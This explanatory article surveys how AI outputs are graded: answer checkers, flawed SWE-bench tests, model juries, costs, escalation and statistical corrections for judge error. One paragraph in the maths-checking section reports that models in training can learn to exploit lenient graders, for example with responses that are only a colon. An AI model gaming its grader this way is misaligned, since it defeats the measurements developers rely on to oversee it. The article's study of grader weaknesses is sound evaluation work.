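| Program | It rejects the right number because a full stop follows it | It accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 |
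| Reference answer | The reference gives last year's return window, so the current one fails | Last year's window passes |

### Checking mathematical answers

Most mathematics benchmark problems have one right answer, which should suit deterministic checks, but that answer can be written in many forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one difficult dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so they may understate how far those models are ahead.

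These results rely on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with human labels (κ = 0.93). Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a checker rejects a rewritten answer, it must be wrong. The method resembles the construct-preserving edits used to test judges.

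| Checker | Returned a verdict | Accepted the rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and algebraic comparisons | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read mathematical typesetting | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% |

Xin says the checkers received identical inputs, but the percentages are not strictly comparable because each score covers only the forms that the checker claims to handle. The problem is clearer with Math-Verify, whose two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. A paper that names the library but not its settings therefore omits part of its measurement specification.

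With Math-Verify set to read typesetting, trivial differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the mistakes. The cascade never rejected a rewritten answer, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them, which needs a different fix. Real models don't produce these variants at the same rates, so these figures don't measure how much a benchmark score would change.

The cascade also passed wrong answers. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so an answer that was off by one always passed when the reference was 10,000 or more and never passed when it was smaller. The overall rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. The shop could make the same mistake if it checked the return window with a 5% tolerance meant for delivery estimates, which would accept an answer of 31 days.

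A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a trained model accepted 78.7% of the answers that Gemini had marked correct, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The answers came from many subjects, including physics and engineering, where formats vary more than in mathematics. But the sample contained only answers marked correct, so a grader that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

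The comparison changes when wrong answers are included. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 was similarly lenient and gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

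Both the models and the tests vary a great deal. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the small model gpt-oss-20b compared answers with an answer key and judged 113 of 114 cases correctly. Its one mistake was to pass an empty answer. But most of the cases were easy, and only 18 presented the right answer in a different form from the key.

Leniency is a greater danger in training, where the model being trained may learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models approved responses that were only a single colon. Huang and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how easily it could be exploited in this way. Some models they trained to grade more accurately were easier to exploit.

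### Software tests that demand too much

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an AI agent a code repository and a description of a problem. Hidden tests then grade the agent's patch, or code change. Some tests must fail before the patch and pass after it, while others must pass both times to check that the patch broke nothing else. The tests come from the human developers' original fix.

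*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch. However, audits of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version with 500 tasks, show that correct patches often fail them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

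OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour missing from the task description. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the audit establishes flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and provides little evidence about the rest.

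An over-strict test partly measures what a model has already seen, because a model can pass it if it remembers the original repair from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled the name from the software's release notes.

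OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process and a reviewer identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. The engineers examined only the 286 tasks that a first filter flagged, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

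Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for over-strict tests. The models read each task's description and tests, then judged whether a reasonable repair could fail the tests. Among tasks whose status was already known, they jointly flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

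To test the flags, the researchers had a model loosen the test requirements that the descriptions left open in the flagged Verified tasks. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Because loosening any test will let more patches pass, they also had the model loosen tests on unflagged tasks, where 29% passed. The difference suggests that the flags identified a real problem, but it doesn't show how many of the newly accepted patches were correct.

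Some loosened tests were clearly too permissive. One should have checked for a particular file path but would accept any absolute path containing "pylint". If every newly accepted patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds.

### Software tests that demand too little

The same benchmark also has tests that accept faulty patches. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified. An AI auditor wrote extra tests for each successful patch to look for inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the original repair. After this audit, 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved. The difference of 26.8 points is a share of all 500 tasks, although the paper describes it as the share of passing patches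 overturned. The share of passing patches is about 31.5%.

Some of those overturned patches may be valid. An extra test counted if the original repair passed it and the agent's patch failed it. A patch could therefore fail for making a different choice that the description allowed, and the original tests became too strict in the same way.

*SWE-ABS* had this problem when its researchers strengthened the tests. In 53 tasks, the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the original repair, so they revised or removed those tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the revised tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Counting all of those patches as incorrect assumes that the revised tests are right.

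Evaluating a new test therefore requires checking that it accepts correct patches as well as counting how many faulty ones it rejects. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs each set of tests on both correct and incorrect patches. *ComBench* (2026), a set of mathematical construction problems, has people check whether its grading programs accept every kind of valid solution or only the stored reference. The shop can likewise run a new check on a few correct answers with varied wording and a few wrong ones.

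### Programs that a model writes

A language model can turn a criterion into a program, which then grades every output without calling the model again. The available evidence suggests that such programs are often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models wrote new tests to repair a benchmark's weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

SWE-Proof tried a more ambitious version, in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formal specifications. A formal specification states precisely how code must behave, and a verifier can use it to check the code for every permitted input instead of a sample. The model's pass rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to about 95% when the researchers supplied a correct specification, but did not improve when the model wrote its own.

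Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit by other AI systems. The most common fault, present in 42.5%, was covering only part of the behaviour the task required, so code could satisfy the specification without solving the problem. The repair tests had mostly been too strict, so checks written by models can be too loose or too strict.

Neither result comes from comparing a model-written program with a judge that applies the same criterion to the same outputs. The shop would have to make that comparison itself, but it can at least inspect a program before using it. A model asked to check the return window might write a program that searches for "30 days". The program would fail an answer that says "thirty days" and pass one that says "Refunds take 30 days, and you have 60 days to return the headphones." Testing the program on these two answers would expose both faults.

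### The SpreadsheetBench comparator

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the benchmark used to test RubricCraft, shows that a program can check a complicated output. It counts a task as solved only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the reference. Hasanbeig and colleagues ran its comparison program with a slightly looser rule. Every cell that the task requires the agent to change must match the reference, and at least 99.8% of the cells that the agent should leave alone must be unchanged.

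The median task has 142 target cells and 6,374 cells to preserve, so an agent can make up to 12 unwanted changes and still pass. The program compares values on 242 tasks, formulas on nine and font colours on eight. It accepts numbers within 1% of the reference.

The benchmark's designers tried to make matching the reference equivalent to solving the task. Each task had to have only one solution, and two experts who had not written the task solved it independently. If their solutions differed from the reference, the team revised the task. This process missed some errors, since the audit of RubricCraft's repairs found faulty reference workbooks.

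Broad instructions also make it hard to guarantee a single solution. One task asks for a thorough audit of a workbook for a company buyout, including replacing fixed numbers with formulas. The reference leaves 0.053 unchanged in one cell. An agent replaced it with a link to another sheet, which calculates 0.018 + 0.035 = 0.053. The edit does what the task asked, but the program compares formulas on this task, so it marked the cell wrong.

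Hasanbeig and colleagues present this as a correct edit that the program fails. The program does wrongly fail the cell, but the workbook would have failed even if the program had accepted the link. Of the 4,436 preserved cells, 46 differed from the reference, and the 99.8% rule allows only eight. The paper doesn't establish whether the other 45 changes were valid. Under the benchmark's original rule, a single differing cell would be enough to fail a workbook.

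Other valid workbooks would probably fail too:

- A workbook with an extra row for notes, because the row moves every cell below it to a new address.
- A workbook that corrects real mistakes in more than 0.2% of the preserved cells, because the program counts corrections as damage.
- On the tasks that compare formulas, a workbook with =B2+C2 where the reference has =SUM(B2:C2), unless the program recognises the two as equivalent.

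Comparing values has the opposite weakness, since a pasted total passes even if the user needs a formula that updates.

Nobody knows how often the program fails valid work. It failed all 37 workbooks whose only differences were in preserved cells, while a judge using RubricCraft's rubrics failed one. Nobody has determined how many of the 37 were valid, so neither result is an error rate. The program also failed 42.6% of the 331 workbooks that had at least 95% of their target cells right, but a single wrong cell can be a serious error in a financial model.

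The same two weaknesses appear in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), which used 1,200 cases to test a program that checks scientific outputs. The program's six false fails were all surfaces with the right shape that the agent had meshed differently. Two of its false passes were wrong circuit values within the numeric tolerance.

### Combining programs and judges

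The simplest hybrid sends each criterion to the grader that suits it. In the AsymmetryZero study, Looram and colleagues assigned 54 criteria to exact matching and 132 to judges. *SpreadsheetBench 2* uses its comparison program for most tasks but sends 24 chart tasks to a model that can read images, because valid charts vary too much in layout for fixed rules. On one model's charts, a majority vote over the judge's verdicts agreed with people 94.5% of the time. Each grader still makes its own kind of error, and an evaluator can assign a criterion to the wrong grader, as the shop would if it tested concision with a word count.

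A second design splits one criterion between a model and a program. The model extracts the return window from the shop's answer, and the program compares it with the policy. A friendly tone can't influence the comparison, so any error must come from the extraction, the comparison rule or the policy document. If an answer gives 60 days for clothing and 30 for electronics, the model may extract the wrong number. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

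Staff can easily check for extraction errors by comparing the extracted number with the answer. The shop should not tell the extracting model that the policy is 30 days, because the model might then report 30 even if the answer contains a different number.

In a third design, one grader reviews some of the other's verdicts. Huang and colleagues first ran a rule-based checker and sent only the answers it rejected to a language model. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The model can accept a correct answer that the checker rejected, such as "1/2" when the reference is "0.5", but it can't catch a wrong answer that the checker accepted, such as 10,001 for 10,000, because accepted answers aren't sent to it. It can also accept wrong answers that the checker rejected.

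Most errors by mathematical answer checkers are rejections of correct answers, so it makes sense for the judge to review only the rejections. Software tests that are too weak accept faulty patches, so the judge should review the patches that pass. A search for "30 days" makes both kinds of error, so the shop would do better to replace it with extraction than to add a reviewer.

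## The cost and speed of grading

Every extra grader, whether a second judge or a reviewer for rejected answers, adds to the cost of an evaluation. One part of that cost stays the same however many answers the shop grades, and the rest grows with each verdict:

total cost = fixed cost + outputs × criteria × judges × runs × price per call.

The fixed cost covers writing and testing the specification, collecting gold labels and writing code. The second part assumes that one judge grades one criterion in each call.

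Suppose the shop pays its staff $40 an hour. They spend 20 hours writing and testing the specification, which costs $800. They also label 300 answers on the three judged criteria at two minutes per verdict, which takes 30 hours and costs $1,200. The word-count program takes an hour. For the price of a call, the shop can use a figure from Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*. An average call to GPT-5.4 in that study had 576 input tokens and cost about a third of a cent. Grading 10,000 answers would then cost:

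| Grader | Fixed cost | Calls | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, for the length criterion | $40 | 0 | Almost nothing |
| One judge, for the other three criteria | $2,000 | 30,000 | $100 |
| Jury of five, for the same three criteria | $2,000 | 150,000 | $500 |

The single judge's calls would cost as much as the preparation only after the shop had graded 200,000 answers, or 40,000 with the jury. A shop that grades a few thousand answers would therefore save little by using a cheaper model.

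With a program, the shop spends money on preparation instead of calls. If staff need ten hours to write and test a program for the return window, it costs $400 and saves about $33 per 10,000 answers compared with one judge. It pays for itself after about 120,000 answers, or 24,000 if it replaces the jury. The shop may want the program even for fewer answers because it is more reliable.

Five judges cost five times as much as one, but they can run at the same time, so the shop only waits for the slowest. A program is fast enough to check an answer before the customer sees it, whereas a judge that reasons for a minute is only practical for grading afterwards.

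### Labels and rubrics

Gold labels are much more expensive when outputs are long. Peng and colleagues estimate the cost of the 500 hours of labelling for RuVerBench at about $24,500, using a US rate of $49 an hour. That is about $10 per label, including two independent verdicts and settling disagreements.

Some of this work has to be repeated when the evaluation changes. If the shop replaces its judge, it can test the new one against the 900 existing labels for about $3. If it rewrites a criterion, the 300 labels for that criterion may no longer be correct, and new ones would take another ten hours.

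Building a rubric automatically has a fixed cost too. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that RubricCraft used an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens per task. At GPT-5.4's prices, that many tokens would cost between $1.44 and $8.63, depending on the split between input and output. All 321 tasks took just under five hours, with five in progress at a time. Once the rubric is final, each new workbook needs only one grading pass.

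Building a rubric takes fewer tokens per workbook when the rubric is used to grade more workbooks. The study graded three workbooks per task, so construction took about 192,000 tokens per workbook. With 100 workbooks per task, it would have taken 5,750 tokens per workbook. The shop can reduce this further by using a policy rubric that covers many questions.

RubricCraft uses most of its tokens to attempt the tasks and grade the attempts, not to edit the rubric. About 80% of the first drafts passed without repair. Since repairs based on a single attempt barely changed the grading, a team with only one attempt per task could probably stop at the first draft and save most of the tokens.

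### A compact jury at 3% of the price

Smaller models cost less per call. Looram and colleagues tested this with two juries of five models, which graded the same submissions under the same contracts. The frontier jury consisted of DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5. The compact jury's models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and included Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Both juries reached 429 criterion verdicts on the work of four AI agents.

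| | Frontier jury | Compact jury |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with a 4–1 split | 17.8% | 32.4% |
| Verdicts with a 3–2 split | 8.9% | 30.7% |
| Output tokens per criterion | 23,000 | 5,800 |
| Cost per criterion | $0.064 | $0.0019 |

The juries reached the same verdict on 75.9% to 89.6% of criteria, depending on which agent's work they graded. The range was 77.8% to 92.1% on the 63 criteria that both juries graded for all four agents. Almost a third of the compact jury's verdicts were 3–2 splits, which would be reversed if one vote on the winning side changed.

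The compact jury cost about 3% as much as the frontier jury. Both received about 5,400 input tokens per criterion, so the saving came from shorter output and lower prices. The compact jury used about 40% as many tokens in total, and each token cost about one-thirteenth as much.

The abstract puts the compact jury's cost at 4.2–5.6% of the frontier jury's and its time at 21.7–27.1%, while the detailed results imply 3–4% and 16–20%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the compact jury costs at least 94% less by either set of figures.

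The paper must have the wrong unit for its times per criterion, which it gives as 496 and 88 milliseconds. Five calls could not plausibly produce 23,000 tokens in half a second. If the unit is seconds, an average call took about 99 seconds for the frontier jury and 18 for the compact one, which are ordinary speeds for such models.

The study had no gold labels, so it shows how often the compact jury matched the frontier jury's verdicts, not which jury was right when they differed. Three of the four authors work at PortexAI, which runs an evaluation platform and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to repeat the comparison.

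### Stable totals and unstable verdicts

Although the juries often disagreed on individual criteria, 70% to 87% of task scores were the same with either jury. Looram and colleagues suggest that these disagreements cancel out in the weighted sums, and that criteria graded by exact match keep the scores stable.

The scores were stable mostly because each task had few judged criteria that could change its score. The agents had completed 245 graded tasks, with 429 verdicts in total, or fewer than two per task on average. The percentages imply that the juries disagreed on 67 of those verdicts. Even if every disagreement had fallen on a different task, 178 tasks, or 73%, would have kept the same score.

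A longer rubric would probably give the shop less stable results. If two juries agree on 84% of verdicts and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three of the shop's judged criteria for 59% of answers. With ten criteria, the figure falls to 17%.

Averages over many answers can still be stable if wrong passes and wrong fails are about equally common and cancel out. A comparison between models also requires the errors to affect each model in the same way. The overall benchmark scores in the study suggest that they did not:

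| Model | Frontier jury | Compact jury |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12.8% | 13.2% |

The ranking is the same, but Gemini's lead over Claude falls from 15.5 points to 5.9.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar pattern with single judges. They graded three research systems on 931 criteria, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the five to six times cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts and ranked the systems in the same order. Three systems can only appear in six orders, so the matching order is weak evidence that the judges are interchangeable. Their scores differed enough that, with a pass mark of 0.70, two systems would have passed under Gemini and none under Claude.

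A cheap jury can therefore be enough for tracking one assistant's average from week to week, because its errors are likely to stay similar as long as the assistant and the questions stay similar. It is poorly suited to blocking a particular answer or telling a developer which criterion an answer failed. Before using the jury to compare different assistants, the shop should check on labelled answers that its errors are similar for each.

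### Better criteria and more runs

Spending more on the same judge is another option. Lail tested several ways to improve GPT-5.4 as a judge on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call. It got an example right only if the correct answer scored higher than all three wrong ones, so a tie for the top score counted as a mistake.

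Two changes worked. One added a sentence to the prompt about what mattered in that category of question, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer for mathematics. The other averaged eight ratings.

| Judge | Ratings per answer | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with added criteria | 1 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with added criteria | 8 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
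| GPT-5.4 mini with added criteria | 8 | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the system sent the prompt once and requested eight replies. Three ratings were enough for about two-thirds of the gain. GPT-5.4 mini with eight ratings and the added criteria matched the full model with eight ratings, at about a quarter of the cost.

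The added criteria gained 3.0 points at almost no extra cost. They improved the specification, because the generic prompt had included qualities such as creativity and depth even for maths problems. Using them required knowing each question's category, which the benchmark supplied, but the shop would have to sort its questions first.

Much of the 9.8-point gain from averaging eight ratings comes from the rule about ties. Single ratings are whole numbers, so they tie far more often than averages do, and averaging reduced the number of ties from 353 to 77. If the correct answer were always one of two tied for first place, breaking ties at random would raise the accuracy of single ratings to about 82% and of averaged ratings to about 84%, a gain of only two points. The gain without the tie rule is probably between two and 9.8 points, because some ties will have involved more than two answers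 or only wrong ones.

This would help to explain why repeated runs help less elsewhere. On RuVerBench, where the judge gives a pass or fail and can't produce a tie between answers, majority voting added at most about 4.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch found that repeating the judge added at most 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points, though they ran each setting only once. The shop's verdicts are also pass or fail, so it should expect a gain closer to these.

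Lail works for Composo AI, an evaluation company, and so has a commercial interest in better judges. The code and data are public. The study used one family of models with reasoning turned off. A judge that reasons before answering may gain less from repetition.

### Several criteria in one call

Batching, or asking about several criteria in one call, avoids resending the output for each one. The saving depends on the output's length. A RuVerBench coding record averages 49,400 tokens, which cost about 12 cents to send at GPT-5.4's prices. Sending it in five separate calls would cost 62 cents. The shop's answers are so short that the judge's own output accounts for over half the cost of a call, and batching the shop's three criteria would save less than 30%.

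Batching reduced accuracy most on coding records, where it also saves the most. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects on research reports, but on coding records every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. In such a call, the judge has to make several decisions about evidence scattered through a very long record.

Prompt caching is a safer way to reduce the cost of grading long outputs. The provider stores the unchanging start of the prompt and charges less for it in later calls. The record has to come before the criterion so that only the end of the prompt changes between calls.

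Batching can also change verdicts without making them less accurate overall. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the prompt. In one case, a judge scored an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when that was the only criterion, but 2 when the prompt included two others.

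The paper tests for interference in four ways:

- **Expansion:** compare the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict when the full list is present.
- **Subsetting:** compare a short list with a longer one that contains it.
- **Reordering:** put the same criteria in a different order.
- **Noise:** add irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

In the expansion test on HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower mostly because conversations had up to ten criteria, and a single changed verdict made the whole conversation a mismatch. Chance can't explain the changed verdicts, because every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when a prompt was repeated.

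The verdicts differ, but these results don't show that the separate ones are better. When the researchers compared both sets with GPT-4.1's verdicts, separate calls agreed slightly more often for two judges and batched calls did for the other two. Seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a judge. But a batched verdict depends on the whole list, so if the shop adds a criterion on greetings, its scores on the return-window criterion may change even though the wording of the return-window criterion hasn't.

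The paper also trains judges to reason about each criterion in a batch as they would in a separate call. On scientific questions, this raised the share of answers that got the same scores both ways on every criterion from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's share stayed at 36%. The trained judges also wrote longer explanations, which uses up part of the saving. All the judges were Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 models, so the shop should test its own by grading a sample of answers both ways.

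### Escalation to a stronger judge

Escalation sends every answer to a cheap grader, then sends only the doubtful ones to an expensive grader. If the cheap verdict costs *a*, the expensive one costs *b*, and a share *q* of answers needs both, the average cost per answer is *a* + *qb*.

For example, the shop could use the compact jury and send its 3–2 splits to the frontier jury. At the prices above, this would cost $0.0019 + 0.307 × $0.064 = $0.022 per criterion, about a third of the frontier jury's price. Looram and colleagues suggest escalating split votes but did not test the method. Escalation would not catch criteria on which the small models agree but are wrong, and escalated answers would take longer because they wait for both juries.

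Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide a way to set the threshold for escalation with a statistical guarantee. Each judge chooses the better of two answers and gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it asks the next, stronger judge, and if the last judge is also unsure, it gives no verdict. The guarantee for each judge is

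P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the highest disagreement rate the user will tolerate. The threshold comes from a sample of human-labelled comparisons, and an unrepresentative sample could produce a bad threshold, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

To find λ, the method starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, and it keeps the last threshold before that limit exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge is confident about 200 labelled items and wrong on 12 (6%). The upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. At 0.8, the judge is confident about 300 items and wrong on 27 (9%). The observed rate is still below 10%, but the upper limit is over 11%, so the method keeps the threshold at 0.9.

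The confidence score has to separate reliable verdicts from doubtful ones, or the system will accept very few. Jung and colleagues found that the probabilities judges assigned to their own verdicts were too high. They instead prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4-turbo's average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.217 to 0.095, but each verdict then takes five calls, which reduces the saving.

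They tested a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo on comparisons of summaries, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system met the target 90.8% of the time, while accepting every GPT-4-turbo verdict with a confidence of at least 90% met it only 42.0% of the time. But the system gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the comparisons, and GPT-4-turbo supplied 43.5% of those verdicts. With an easier target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, the system gave a verdict on 79.1% of comparisons, and the two cheaper models supplied 88.1% of those verdicts.

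These models are outdated, but the calibration method works with any judge. A more recent test shows that results depend heavily on the confidence signal. Lail used the spread of eight ratings from GPT-5.4 mini to decide how many times to call the full model, but the spread was only weakly related to mistakes. A low-budget version of this method reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight ratings from the mini model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

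The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* also assumes that future items resemble the labelled ones. If the shop updates its assistant or starts selling a new kind of product, it has to recheck the threshold with new labels. The guarantee assumes the human majority is correct, too, so annotators who don't know the returns policy would pass on their mistakes.

The more serious limitation for the shop is that the guarantee covers all accepted verdicts together. In the first section's example, only 10% of the answers were wrong, so a program that passed everything would meet a 90% target. The shop should therefore calibrate passes separately, to limit the share of passed answers that give customers the wrong window. That limit would need to be below 10%, because a program that passed everything would already meet a 10% limit.

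## Correcting a score for known judge errors

If the shop only wants to know how often its assistant gives the right return window, it can tolerate some wrong verdicts. Once it has measured how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can use those error rates to estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate. The estimate doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

### Why a raw pass rate is biased

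Let θ be the true pass rate, the share of answers that meet the criterion. The judge passes a share q₁ of those answers (its sensitivity) and fails a share q₀ of the others (its specificity), so it wrongly passes 1 − q₀ of them. Its expected pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Subtracting θ gives the bias, which is the share of false passes minus the share of false fails:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁).

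Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel at only one true pass rate, (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁). For a judge with a sensitivity (q₁) of 0.95 and a specificity (q₀) of 0.60, that rate is 89%. The judge overrates any assistant whose true pass rate is lower and underrates any whose true pass rate is higher.

Grading more answers doesn't reduce this bias. It only makes the wrong figure look more precise.

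### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Collecting the terms in θ turns the first formula into p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the judge above passes 80% of the assistant's answers. The corrected pass rate is

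(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 72.7%.

To check this, take 1,000 answers, of which 727 are right. The judge passes about 691 of the right answers and 109 of the 273 wrong ones, for a total of 800 passes.

In practice the shop has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from answers that have both a gold label and a verdict, known as a calibration set. The corrected score therefore has two sources of uncertainty, and a confidence interval has to include both. If the judge grades n answers, and the calibration set has m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

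[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Suppose the shop has 10,000 verdicts and labels for 300 randomly chosen answers, about 218 of them right and 82 wrong. If we ignored the uncertainty from the labels, the 95% interval for the corrected score would be 72.7% ± 1.4 percentage points. Including it widens the interval to ± 6.7 points. Grading 100,000 answers would narrow that only to ± 6.5, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

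The 300 labels alone would give an interval of 5.0 points either side. The correction removed the bias but left the shop with a less precise estimate than its staff's labels would give on their own. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make a corrected score more precise than human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both to do so, even at a true pass rate of 50%, which is the most favourable case. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

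The shop can narrow the interval a little by choosing which answers to label. A random sample contains few wrong answers, so the estimate of specificity is rough. Splitting the 300 labels more evenly between right and wrong answers would reduce the margin from 6.7 points to about 6.2. But staff can't tell which answers are wrong until they label them. They could create wrong answers by editing right ones, but the judge may catch those more easily than real mistakes.

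The correction can also require more labels than a quick reading of the paper suggests. In one example, about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 points for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 30%. That judge would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were wrong, so the corrected score is zero and the interval extends only above it. At an observed pass rate of 50%, the same width would require almost 900 labels for this judge, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

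### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two sets of answers but never estimates sensitivity or specificity. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the rest:

PPI estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate − gold pass rate, both on the labelled answers).

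If the judge passes 240 of the 300 labelled answers and the staff pass 218, the judge's average error is +7.3 points. Subtracting that from 80% gives 72.7% again.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the gold pass rate and adjusts it by a weight λ times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, which for the shop is about 0.66. These are the expected results with 10,000 verdicts and 300 labels:

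| Estimate | Expected value | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 80.0% | ±0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 72.7% | ±6.7 points |
| Gold labels alone | 72.7% | ±5.0 points |
| PPI | 72.7% | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | 72.7% | ±4.0 points |

The ranking of the three corrections holds in general. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for large random samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no estimator of this general kind has a lower variance than PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

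They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. PPI++ was clearly more precise than the other corrections, but not more precise than using the labels alone. Each comparison had 41 to 49 labels, which would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points without a judge. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed with the voters too weakly to add much information.

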